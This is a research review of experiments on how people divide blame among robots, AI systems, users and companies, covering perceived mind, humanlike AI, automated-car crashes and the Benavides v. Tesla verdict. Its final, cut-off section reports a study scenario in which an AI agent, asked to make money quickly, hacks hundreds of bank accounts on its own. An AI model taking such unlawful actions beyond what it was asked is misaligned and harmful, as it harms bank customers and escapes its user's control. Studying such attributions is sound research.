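### Whether a robot knew the risk

Knowing about a risk and taking it anyway is recklessness, which is a good reason to blame a person. Stuart and Kneer used their story about Jarvis and the fertiliser to test whether people attribute this kind of knowledge to robots. Their 513 participants were about as willing to say that the robot knew it would pollute the groundwater as they were to say this of the human employee or the company. Participants could also rate more cautious wordings, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution, or "knew"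 in inverted commas, but they didn't favour these for the robot.

Stuart and Kneer conclude that people mean it literally when they say a robot knows something. But in the versions where participants attributed knowledge, the story already included the words "Jarvis knows this", so their agreement may show only that they had read those words. Participants also rated each wording separately, so they never had to choose between literal and metaphorical knowledge.

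A second experiment avoids some of this difficulty. Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, told 347 people that Jarvis was aware of a 20 per cent chance of polluting the groundwater, but varied what sort of robot it was:

- The simplest version had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar", but not "pollution" or "human health".
- A more advanced version had those concepts too, and could form and test ideas about what people were thinking.
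- The most advanced version also had something resembling emotions.

Participants were much less willing to say that the simplest robot knew it was putting people's health at risk, and they blamed it less than the other two. Adding emotions made no significant difference. This is better evidence that perceived experience matters little for blame than Dawtry and Callan's near-zero ratings, because here the researchers deliberately varied something close to experience. The test is still limited, because the robot's "distress" meant a low battery or an overheated motor.

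Participants thought using the fertiliser was about equally wrong whichever robot did it. They were apparently willing to say that a robot had done something wrong without blaming it, as people might with a small child.

In the first experiment, participants also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill. People usually blame humans more when harm occurs. Stuart and Kneer suggest that a real injury makes people look for a human who can answer for it, so they stop treating the robot as a culprit. This is speculative, since participants who read about the robot did not rate any human. The difference in blame was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047), and not significant when it did not (p = 0.078). But if the suggestion is right, people's views of a robot's mind may depend partly on whom they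 want to blame. When the harm occurred, participants were less willing to say that the robot had known about the pollution than that the human had, although the story said so in both cases.

### Blaming a robot for not trying and for not being able

Experiments so far suggest that people blame a robot more when it seems more capable. In *When robots appear to have a mind*, van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019) looked at one reason for this. According to the psychologist Bernard Weiner's theory, people excuse a student who fails a test despite trying hard, but not one who went out partying instead. They examined whether people judge robots in the same way.

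The 63 participants watched seven videos of a small humanoid robot failing at a task. In one task, the robot was supposed to put a toy giraffe in a box. Some participants saw the giraffe slip from its hands, which looked like a lack of ability. Others saw the robot grasp the giraffe properly and throw it away, which looked like a lack of effort.

The robot that seemed not to be trying got higher ratings for agency (2.80 against 2.12 out of 5) and for blame (2.04 against 1.55). Perceived agency and blame were strongly correlated (0.82). But participants were no angrier with this robot and no more inclined to put it away, so their blame seems to have been mild. Throwing a giraffe is also more surprising than dropping it, and the difference in blame disappeared once van der Woerdt and Haselager controlled for how predictable the robot seemed.

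People can also blame a robot for a simple mistake. Van der Woerdt and Haselager describe a 2012 experiment in which Kahn and colleagues had a robot misjudge participants' performance in a game, which cost them a $20 prize. Sixty-five per cent of the participants held the robot morally accountable to some degree.

The robot had obviously failed in these experiments, but this was not obvious in the money game from *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, by Yuji Kawai and colleagues. Their 48 Japanese participants played ten rounds with a human, ten with a robot and ten with a computer. In each round, both players chose either to ask for more money or to give it to the other. If both asked for more, both lost money, and if both gave it away, neither got any. The researchers falsely told participants that past players had earned 500 yen on average, and they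 made the partner's choices random. Everybody therefore earned less than expected and could reasonably blame themselves or their partner.

Participants who perceived more agency in the robot tended to see it less as the cause, with a moderately strong correlation (−0.40). They also tended to hold it less responsible (−0.43), while perceived experience was associated with holding it more responsible (0.34). The scores for cause and responsibility are each participant's rating of the robot minus their rating of themselves, so a low score could mean that they faulted the robot less or themselves more.

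*Mind perception and causal attribution for failure in a game*, an earlier experiment with the same game, found that people attributed a failure more to partners they saw as having less agency, whether the partner was a human, a robot or a computer. Matsui and Koike (2021), in *Who Is to Blame?*, describe this as a finding about responsibility, but Kawai and colleagues, whose team ran the experiment, say it measured only who people thought had caused the failure.

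The distinction helps to explain why perceived agency seems to increase blame in some experiments and reduce it in others. When two partners fail and nobody knows who made the mistake, people have to work out the cause, and they naturally suspect the partner that seems less capable. If the robot clearly made the mistake, people judge whether it could have done better, and a more capable robot is harder to excuse. These are different steps in the Path Model, but people who think the robot caused a failure also tend to hold it responsible. The correlation between the two judgements was 0.81 in Kawai and colleagues' experiment.

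The studies also measured different things as "agency". In the game, it was mostly planning, thought and memory, and participants rated the robot higher on it than the human. Van der Woerdt and Haselager asked about control and the ability to make one's own decisions, which make a mistake harder to excuse, whereas skill at thinking and planning makes a partner less likely to have made it.

Matsui and Koike's own results don't fit this explanation neatly. Their 319 participants played a sound-guessing game with a virtual partner that looked like a human, a robot, a dog or an angel, or was only a voice. The game always ended with the partner saying one of them had made a mistake. Participants took less responsibility when playing with the robot than with the angel. But a partner's apparent agency was almost uncorrelated with how many participants thought the mistake was their own (−0.06). With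 only five partners to compare, that correlation is very weak evidence either way.

### Where the makers are

Under the Path Model, a robot's inability to do a job excuses the robot, but not whoever built it or chose to use it. A technically trained person might say this, but participants in nearly all these experiments could not, because the researchers did not ask about makers. Furlough and colleagues asked about the human working with the robot, the game experiments asked about the participants themselves, and Dawtry and Callan asked about managers, an officer and an operator. Kneer and Stuart asked about the company that deployed Jarvis. Participants blamed the company slightly less when the robot was more sophisticated, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.055).

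Only Horstmann and Krämer asked about makers, and they used a single scale with the robot at one end and its programmers at the other, which has the same drawback as a fixed-sum allocation. The two descriptions also differed in what the programmers had done. In one, a programmer had written the insults, which is a good reason to hold that person responsible whatever one thinks of Pepper's mind.

Dawtry and Callan's separate ratings are better evidence of whether blame shifts between machines and people. Participants blamed the safety manager no more when the device was a mere machine, and they blamed the officer and the operator no more when ABTAC was less sophisticated. Throughout, they blamed these people considerably more than the machine. So lower perceived agency reduced blame for the machine without increasing blame for these people.

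That may not hold for makers. A safety manager has to protect workers from dangerous equipment whatever it is called, but a manufacturer that lets a machine act without supervision takes a risk it could have avoided. People might then blame the maker more because the machine is autonomous. Dawtry and Callan report this pattern from research on self-driving cars, and it is the opposite of what the common belief implies.

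## Perceived mind and the company's share of the blame

In 2020, Stanford Medical Center put only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians on its priority list for COVID-19 vaccine doses, although the list included some administrators and remote workers. At least 100 residents protested. The hospital's leaders apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms".

An excuse like this might work better if the AI system seems like a person. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues that responsibility looks less clear when people say a system "decided" something than when they say a company configured, tested and deployed the system. If these critics are right, people who see little mind in AI, as experts supposedly do, should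 blame its makers more.

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested this more directly than the robot experiments, most of which left the makers out. Joo asked about the programmer and the company separately in three studies, and varied how humanlike the AI seemed in two of them. Participants in all three studies answered in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

### Dividing 100 per cent of the responsibility

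In the first study, 180 participants each read three of five stories based on real incidents. One story was about the Stanford vaccine list, and another was about an AI in Google Photos that labelled a user's African American friends as gorillas. Participants rated the extent to which the AI could do things like plan (perceived agency) and feel emotions (perceived experience). They then divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among four parties.

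| Party | Average share | Correlation with perceived agency | Correlation with perceived experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 8% | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Programmer | 40% | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| Company | 35% | −0.19 | −0.23 |
| Government | 17% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share of the blame and the company a smaller one, but they gave the programmer about the same share as other people did. These results held when Joo controlled for how familiar participants said they were with AI.

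Perceived experience predicted the AI's share of the blame better than perceived agency did. In the robot experiments, perceived experience made little difference. When Joo analysed experience and agency together, agency no longer significantly predicted the company's share. The effect of experience on the company's share is unclear because the published figure repeats the one for the AI, apparently by mistake.

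The shares of blame must add up to 100 per cent, which explains part of the negative correlation between perceived mind and the company's share. Suppose one participant thinks the programmer deserves 40 units of blame, the company 35, the government 15 and the AI 10. These add up to 100, so they are also percentages. A second participant agrees about the three human parties but thinks the AI deserves 35 units. The total is now 125, and the company's share falls to 28 per cent (35 divided by 125), although both participants think the company deserves the same amount of blame.

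In Joo's study, each extra point of perceived mind went with 3.8 percentage points more blame for the AI and 3.0 points less for the company. If the human parties had lost blame in proportion to their shares, the company would have lost only about 1.4 points. The company therefore seems to have lost more than a proportional amount, though the 95 per cent confidence interval for its loss, 1.6 to 4.3 points, starts just above that figure. Joo suggests that a programmer who built an AI can hardly claim that it acted alone, while a company is more distant and its workings are harder to see.

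An earlier experiment on real AI failures found no sign that people excuse the makers. *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations* (Shank and DeSanti, 2018) used seven events from the news, such as an AI beauty-contest judge that chose mostly light-skinned winners. Some participants read a version with the moral violation and others read a version without it. The violation made participants think the AI was more in the wrong, but did not change how wrong they thought the organisation, the programmer or the users were. Participants who saw more mind in the AI also thought it was more in the wrong.

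Shank and DeSanti's result about technical information is weaker than Stuart and Kneer's summary suggests. Information about the algorithm increased perceived mind only marginally, so the result is weak evidence against the idea that expertise reduces perceived mind.

### An AI with a dog and a favourite film

Joo's second study, with 163 participants, used separate ratings. In one story, a university's AI program decided the order in which medical workers got vaccinated. In another, an AI censored important news. Each story had a control version and a humanlike version, in which the AI was "Tay", a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and coffee, has a dog and loves *Star Wars*. These personal details raised perceived mind from 2.31 to 3.03 out of 7.

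The table shows participants' average ratings of how much each party was at fault, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). The last two columns convert these averages into shares of the blame, counting "not at all" as zero.

| Party | Rating, plain AI | Rating, humanlike AI | Share, plain AI | Share, humanlike AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 9% | 12% |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 32% | 31% |
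| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 31% | 31% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 27% | 26% |

Participants blamed the humanlike AI more (p = 0.02) and, if anything, blamed the company more too (p = 0.08). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in blame for the company runs from a fall of 0.04 points to a rise of 0.83, so if Tay protected the company at all, the effect was probably tiny. The company's calculated share of the blame still fell slightly, from 31.3 to 30.7 per cent, because blame for the AI rose proportionally more. Asking participants to divide a fixed total of blame could therefore have made a bad result for the company look mildly good.

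Joo used percentages again in the third study, in which 101 people read about a video company whose AI showed violent clips to a three-year-old. In the humanlike version, the AI was called "Tony" and described as a fun-loving guitarist who could make intentional decisions. Joo also made the roles in the story clearer. The company planned and funded the AI, a programmer called Hana developed it, and the company's AI management team shared the final decisions about videos with the algorithm.

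The AI received 10.2 per cent of the blame when it was Tony and 5.8 per cent when it had no personality. The company received 23.2 per cent when the AI was Tony and 29.5 per cent when it had no personality. Joo reports both differences as significant (p = 0.04 and 0.045), but used one-tailed tests, which can only detect an effect in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed tests would give p-values of about 0.08 and 0.09.

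The company also lost more than the AI gained. The programmer's share rose by about 3 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. The combined share of the company, its management team and the programmer was 83.0 per cent in the plain version and 78.7 per cent in the humanlike one. This loss of 4.3 points almost equals the AI's gain of 4.4. The format makes the two match if the government's share stays the same, as it did. The study therefore gives some evidence that people assign the company a smaller share of the blame when the AI has a personality, but not that they think better of the makers as a whole.

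Joo acknowledges that the results depend on how the studies measured blame, and urges caution. Joo still concludes that perceiving a mind in AI "diminishes accountability" for the company, but the only study with separate ratings does not support that.

### Which people a humanlike AI protects

In 2018, Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, having promoted it as the creation of an artificial intelligence. All the money went to Obvious, the Paris art collective that had selected, printed and marketed the image. None went to Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old whose code Obvious seems to have lightly adapted, or to the researchers who had invented the underlying technique.

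*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments based on this case. In some versions the artwork sold at a prestigious auction house, and in others it violated copyright and led to a fine. The second experiment described the AI either as a tool that a human artist used or as an artist in its own right.

When the AI was described as an artist, participants held the human artist less responsible, and held both the AI and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible. They followed the same pattern when dividing about $400,000 in prize money or fines among the humans. Unlike the money, the responsibility ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total, so the artist's rating didn't have to fall when the others rose.

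This does not fit well with the idea that humanising an AI protects its makers. The technologist is clearly a maker, while the artist both trains the system and uses it. Perhaps an "AI artist" seems to do the human artist's job, leaving the human with less to be responsible for. It would not seem to do the technologist's job, because somebody still had to build it. The programmers in Joo's study also kept roughly their usual share of the blame when the AI seemed to have more of a mind.

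Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested whether wording similarly affects how responsible people hold a company. In the study, 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous home cure for a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. was the grammatical subject and "made an error when it recommended" the cure. The other version described the model as something the company had created. The students rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients separately, from 1 to 100, and also rated their own experience with AI.

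Petersen and Almor conclude that making Dr. A.I. the subject reduced the company's responsibility, especially in the eyes of more experienced students. But the company's average rating was higher when Dr. A.I. was the subject (72) than when it was not (69). The statistical model also fits their conclusion poorly. Its coefficients for wording and for the interaction between wording and experience have opposite signs, so the effect of wording either weakened or reversed as experience rose. Perhaps the wording made the least experienced students blame the company more and the most experienced blame it less. *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, a thesis about an AI adviser that gives wrong medical advice, found no significant difference in responsibility between humanised and mechanical descriptions.

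In Petersen and Almor's study, students with more AI experience held the AI less responsible (a correlation of −0.29), as the common belief predicts, but they did not hold the company more responsible (−0.03). The quarter with the most experience gave the AI an average of 34, compared with 60 among the quarter with the least. The same two groups gave the company 66 and 70. Few of these students were experts, though, and on average they rated their own experience at only 20 out of 100.

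### Tools that share responsibility

An AI may reduce a person's responsibility even if it has no mind. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver with an AI assistant that gives advice by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants consistently described the assistant as a tool. They also rated how much they agreed that the assistant and the driver were each responsible for the outcome, on a scale from −100 to 100.

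When the car crashed, participants rated an active assistant 47 points more responsible than an inactive one, and rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant was active. When the driver avoided a crash, these differences were 137 and 43 points. The assistant therefore got more credit for success than blame for failure, and participants still held the driver clearly more responsible than the assistant after a crash. Whether the assistant used a voice or a vibrating wheel made no difference, although a voice is more humanlike.

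In a follow-up with 194 people, Longin and colleagues replaced the assistant with a warning system that did not use AI. Participants did not rate this device as more responsible when it was active. The researchers conclude that people share responsibility with a tool only if it has AI. The evidence is less clear for the driver, whose responsibility rating still fell by 17 points with the ordinary device. This drop was not significant in the main analysis, but its published confidence interval (6 to 29 points) does not include zero. They also compared AI with ordinary technology across two separate studies, instead of randomly assigning people to one or the other.

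Even so, people who call an AI a tool evidently don't always treat it as one when they judge an accident. So an engineer who insists that a chatbot is "just a tool" could still partly excuse the person using it. Longin and colleagues did not ask whether the same engineer would excuse the maker.

### An algorithm named Charles

Marketing researchers have also studied what people think of a company after its algorithm fails. Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, told 372 online participants about an investment company whose customers had lost money through an error. The error came from a financial manager, a financial algorithm, or a financial algorithm called Charles. Participants rated the company and said how much of a possible $5 bonus they would donate through the company to a hunger charity.

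| Source of the error | Attitude to the company (higher is better) | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| Financial manager | 3.63 | $1.57 |
| Algorithm called Charles | 3.74 | $1.60 |
| Algorithm with no name | 4.25 | $2.05 |

In this experiment, people were more forgiving of the company when an algorithm had made the mistake, but giving the algorithm a human name almost eliminated this advantage. Srinivasan, quoted in McCombs School of Business' *Sorry, Siri*, advises companies that give their programs names and personalities to be more vigilant about errors and to plan for damage control.

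Srinivasan and Abi argue that giving an algorithm a name makes people see more agency in it, hold it more responsible and therefore think less of the company. But they did not measure perceived agency in this experiment, and participants rated the source of the error as only slightly more human with the name (4.26 out of 7) than without it (4.15). The name may have lowered opinions of the company in some other way, for instance by making it seem flippant about its customers' money.

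An experiment about a car recall at Fiat Chrysler measured perceived agency and compared an algorithm's mistake with one by employees. People who saw more agency in the source of the error held it more responsible, and people who held it more responsible thought worse of the company, which is the opposite of scapegoating. But perceived agency also had a direct link with a better opinion of the company (0.31), which was stronger than its indirect link, through responsibility, with a worse opinion (about −0.11). Overall, people who saw more agency had a slightly better opinion of Fiat Chrysler, so perceived agency cannot fully explain why people are lenient about algorithms.

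Participants also thought worse of Twitter for showing offensive posts when they read that its algorithm had learned from past data (4.21) than when they read only that it used an algorithm (4.76). Their reaction seems to run opposite to Matthias's argument that learning machines weaken the case for holding makers responsible. They may have thought a company takes a bigger risk when it lets an algorithm learn for itself. In another experiment, a university's algorithm wrongly rejected Asian American applicants. Participants thought worse of the university when the algorithm had misjudged applicants' personalities (3.76) than when it had used the wrong test scores (4.46). Srinivasan and Abi think judging personality makes an algorithm seem more human, though participants may simply have objected to software judging personality.

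These are attitudes to a brand, which can change for reasons other than blame. In the experiment with Charles, participants did not rate how much blame the algorithm or the company deserved. Someone could assign more of the blame to Charles and still think less of the company.

### When humanising an AI protects a company

A company has the most to gain when people must divide a fixed amount of responsibility and can assign some of it to the AI. Under those conditions, the companies in Joo's study received a smaller share. But the protection was modest, because even Tony got less than half as much responsibility as the company. It may also be unreliable. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a mock-juror study by Nguyen and colleagues, found almost no correlation between people's tendency to anthropomorphise AI and the AI system's share of fault.

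There is little experimental evidence that making an AI more humanlike reduces blame for its company when participants don't have to divide a fixed total of blame between the two. The strongest apparent evidence comes from Mello and colleagues, in *The effects of AI anthropomorphism on trust and responsibility*. Their 430 participants read about good and bad actions by a home assistant that was humanlike to varying degrees. The more humanlike assistants drew more blame, and participants who held the AI more responsible tended to hold its company less responsible (a correlation of −0.68). But that correlation compares participants with one another, so it doesn't show that making the assistant more humanlike led anyone to hold the company less responsible. In Mara and colleagues' mushroom follow-up, people who blamed the AI more also blamed its developers more.

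Even if the total amount of blame isn't fixed, blame can shift from people to a machine when the machine does more of the work. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people judged a legal decision in which the AI's role was small, moderate or large. On separate seven-point scales, the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 3.87 as the AI's role grew, and the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, likewise found that more blame for one agent meant less for the other, whether the agents were humans or machines. These results concern people who share a task with a machine. A company that builds or deploys the machine is in a different position because it chose to give the machine a larger role.

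A humanlike AI is therefore more likely to protect the person whose work it seems to take over, such as Epstein and colleagues' artist, than the people who built it. If it seems to take over an employee's work, the company may be no better off than if a person had made the mistake, as with Charles. The company could still benefit if people accept that the AI acted independently of it, but people may not see current AI systems as capable enough of wrongdoing for that. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 Americans rated 14 AI systems and 12 other things on moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong. The highest-rated AI, a self-driving Tesla, averaged 55 out of 100, about the same as a chimpanzee and well below a corporation.

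## Crashes of automated cars

Cars can be partly or fully automated, so their crashes show how blame changes as a machine does more of the driving. In a partly automated car, such as a Tesla on Autopilot, the system steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. A fully automated car needs no driver.

### From the driver to the manufacturer

As cars do more of the driving, people generally blame the driver less and the manufacturer more. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* (2020), 396 people read about crashes in which a manually driven, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous car hit a pedestrian. They judged how much to blame the driver or user, the pedestrian, the car, the manufacturer and the government. When the car was fully autonomous, they put little blame on the user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government. They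 also blamed the government more when the crash was severe.

In *Blame of crash causation across varying levels of vehicle automation* (2019), 37.4 per cent of undergraduates blamed the driver of a fully automated car for a crash, although they could also blame the pedestrian, the car, the government, the manufacturer or the programmer. They may have thought that anyone who gets into such a car accepts the risk, or they may have doubted that a car could drive without supervision.

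In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick compared harm caused by human drivers and soldiers with identical harm caused by autonomous cars and robot soldiers. The less the human was involved, the more participants blamed the manufacturer and the technology company's executives, whether they rated each party separately or divided a total amount of blame among them. Participants also blamed the manufacturer and executives more when the human didn't know about the programming that led to the harm.

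A self-driving car is independent of its driver, who no longer controls it, but not of the company that designed it to drive. In the Path Model's terms, the driver loses the capacity to prevent a crash and perhaps the obligation too, while the manufacturer takes on more of both. The manufacturer's blame can therefore rise even if people's view of the car's mind hasn't changed. Sparrow's argument that a weapon's autonomy helps to excuse the people behind it would suggest the opposite, but it uses "autonomous" in a different sense.

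These experiments can't show whether a car's perceived mind also affects blame, because the driver's job changed along with the car, as the human's job did in Furlough and colleagues' robot scenarios. A better test would compare two cars that do exactly the same driving but differ in how much of a mind they seem to have.

### When the driver and the car both fail

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, became the first automated car to kill a pedestrian, a woman crossing the road. The car detected the need to brake only a few seconds before the crash and then didn't brake. Its back-up driver was also late to notice her and braked too late. A county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal charges, while the press focused on how distracted the driver had been. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

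Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, suspected that this reaction was typical. They had noticed a similar one after the first fatal Autopilot crash, in 2016, when a rumour spread that the Tesla's driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. Investigators found no evidence for the rumour.

Their five studies used hypothetical crashes of cars with two drivers. One drove while the other monitored and could intervene, and either could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the first driver was on a safe course until the second swerved into a pedestrian. Participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, with no reliable difference between person and machine.

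In other stories, the first driver headed for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in, as in Tempe. Both were now at fault, but participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine on a 100-point scale in each of the first two studies. (These ratings combine blame with causal responsibility.)

The gap arose mainly because people blamed the machine less when a human was also involved. The table shows the machine's average ratings for failing to avoid the pedestrian.

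| Who was driving | First study (786 people) | Second study (779 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | not tested | 75.6 |
| Machine, with another machine monitoring | 68.0 | not tested |
| Machine, with a person monitoring | 57.2 | 59.5 |
| Person, with a machine monitoring | 53.4 | 48.5 |

Participants rated the two drivers separately, so the format doesn't explain the machine's lower ratings. Awad and colleagues suggest that people prefer to explain an event by somebody's voluntary action rather than by a physical cause, and a machine may seem more like a physical cause. A more ordinary explanation is that a company may seem less at fault if it told the driver to supervise the car and catch its mistakes than if it promised a car that needs no supervision.

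In the second study, some participants rated the car and others rated the company that made it. Awad and colleagues combined the two sets of ratings, noting that they were similar. People who excused the car therefore don't seem to have blamed its maker instead.

Awad and colleagues conclude that juries will tend to let manufacturers off when a driver is also at fault, and that national regulation may be needed to make cars safer. But the gap varied widely between studies. It was 11 points when 375 people read realistic newspaper articles about a crash, and under 3 when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans did the same (95 per cent confidence interval about 1 to 4). The larger sample still rated the machine at about 66 out of 100. A bias that small would hardly protect a manufacturer in court, although a jury that hears about a particular driver's carelessness could react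 more strongly.

### Drivers who could hardly have reacted

The driver in Awad and colleagues' stories could have prevented the crash, but real drivers often can't, because it is hard to stay alert while supervising a machine for a long time. Even highly trained pilots struggle to do it.

In a 2022 experiment, 250 people with driving licences read about Robyn, whose partly automated car had driven for a long time without trouble. The car then suddenly prompted Robyn to take over, Robyn failed to, and the car crashed. Depending on the version, Robyn had been paying attention, using the entertainment system, or thinking about something else, such as dinner.

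Participants rated Robyn's awareness of the situation about 31 points lower out of 100 when Robyn was distracted, and the less aware they thought Robyn was, the less able they thought Robyn was to avoid the crash. But they held Robyn about 10 points more responsible when distracted than when attentive, and those who thought Robyn less able to avoid the crash did not hold Robyn less responsible. Nor did participants hold Robyn less responsible for daydreaming than for playing with the entertainment system. In every version, they held Robyn far more responsible than the car or its manufacturer.

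This looks like a problem for the Path Model, in which nobody deserves blame for an unintended harm they had no capacity to prevent. But the participants' comments suggest that they blamed Robyn for what happened before the emergency, when there was still time to pay attention. Many wrote that Robyn had chosen to use such a car, should have expected it to fail at some point, and was supposed to keep watching the road. That criticism is reasonable if Robyn was using the entertainment system, but harder to justify if Robyn's mind wandered, since the monotony of supervising the car makes this likely. Participants also rated how "responsible" each party was, so some may have been thinking more about the driver's duties than about fault.

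The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure that they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. The back-up driver in Tempe is a possible example, though a distracted driver may also be partly at fault.

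Participants who wrote about the manufacturer's shortcomings held it more responsible and Robyn less. Those who objected that a car is only a machine and so can't be blamed tended to hold both Robyn and the manufacturer less responsible. Similarly, participants in research by Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha who rejected the idea of blaming a machine did not blame its developer more.

The few participants who mentioned how easily people get distracted and how slowly they react were more lenient towards Robyn. Knowledge of human attention may therefore matter most here, and a software engineer might not have it. The researchers did not test this by explaining these limits to some participants and not others.

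### What people expect a car to be able to do

People's beliefs about what automated cars are good at can also affect blame, without changing how much of a mind they think the cars have. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, showed 206 people in the UK six incidents, such as a child running out between parked cars. Half read that the driver was an advanced computer system with an impeccable safety record, and half that it was an experienced human with an equally good record.

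In five of the six incidents, participants blamed the computer more than the human for the same driving. They blamed the human more in the sixth, in which pedestrians crossed the road after getting off a bus. Zhang and colleagues thought this was because a good driver who sees a stopped bus knows that people may walk out from behind it. In the other incidents, the danger appeared without warning, and avoiding it depended on fast reactions, which people expect of machines.

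Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on another 200 people by changing the warning signs. In one version, a pedestrian at the kerb faces the road and looks both ways before stepping out. In another, the pedestrian faces away and steps backwards into the road. Participants blamed the computer more than the human driver when there was little warning, and blamed the human driver more when there was plenty. The effect was small and only moderately certain (p = 0.032). The researchers also inferred the stereotypes from this pattern rather than asking participants what they thought computers and people do well.

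Still, their explanation fits the Path Model and suggests one way expertise could affect blame. An engineer who knows that a system reacts quickly but often misjudges stationary objects would excuse different crashes than someone who knows only that computers are fast. Whether the engineer then blamed the manufacturer would depend on whether it could have fixed the weakness or had warned drivers about it. Zhang and colleagues recommend user training and say manufacturers should promptly disclose what their cars can and cannot do.

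General attitudes to the technology mattered much less. Participants who trusted automated cars more before the experiment were more willing to trust the system after an incident (correlations of about 0.6), but they blamed it about as much as other participants did (correlations of −0.05 to 0.07). Surveys that measure only trust may therefore not show how much people would blame an automated car after an incident.

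None of these experiments tested how much participants knew about automated driving. The closest measure comes from the experiment about Robyn, in which 201 of the 250 participants said they rarely or never drove a partly automated car. Regular users might be more forgiving of a driver whose attention lapses, because they know how it happens. Or they might be harsher, as the experienced Windows users in Vishwanath and LaVail's study were towards other users.

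### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour, past a stop sign and a flashing red light, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

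McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family, who also sued Tesla. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. The jury assigned the rest of the blame to McGee, as TechCrunch's *Tesla loses bid to overturn $243M Autopilot verdict* reports. It was the first federal jury to decide a case about a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

Tesla's share of the fault made it liable for about $43 million of the roughly $129 million in compensation. The jury also ordered it to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, for a total of $243 million. So the jurors thought McGee was more at fault, but they evidently did not think his recklessness excused the company.

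The case against Tesla was about what it should have built. The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three safety features:

- a restriction on where drivers could use Autopilot
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla replied that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety systems. The groups also argued that braking for hazards outside the lane would make cars stop for dangers that weren't there and risk being hit from behind.

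Both sides argued about obligation and capacity, and neither argument depended on how much of a mind Autopilot seemed to have. Technical knowledge could support either side, depending on whether an engineer first thought of how easily a company can add a camera or how often automatic brakes respond to false alarms.

Tesla's advertising may have mattered too. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*, written before the trial, describes a 2016 Tesla video in which viewers read that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". The piece suggests that juries may be more willing to blame designers than users when companies market cars as autonomous. That would be another way that apparent autonomy increases the blame placed on a maker.

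The verdict only partly supports Awad and colleagues' prediction. The jury blamed the driver more, and by a wider margin than the study's national sample, whose ratings would convert to roughly 51 per cent for the human and 49 per cent for the machine. But McGee behaved much worse than a driver who only fails to intervene, and punitive damages of $200 million do not suggest that the jury was lenient towards the manufacturer.

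The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the judgment or at least cap the punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The cap would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

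## AI agents that break the law to reach a goal

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself instead of only answering questions. An automated car that hits a pedestrian has failed at its task, but an AI agent can do harm even when it succeeds, by breaking the law to reach its goal. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied whom people blame in such cases, using five experiments with 689 people in the UK and the US.

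All five were about the same crime. In the basic story, Henry Brown, an ordinary user of a popular AI system, asks it to "generate money quickly". The AI works out on its own that the best way is to hack into hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. Participants rated Henry and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on four questions:

- how far each had caused the outcome
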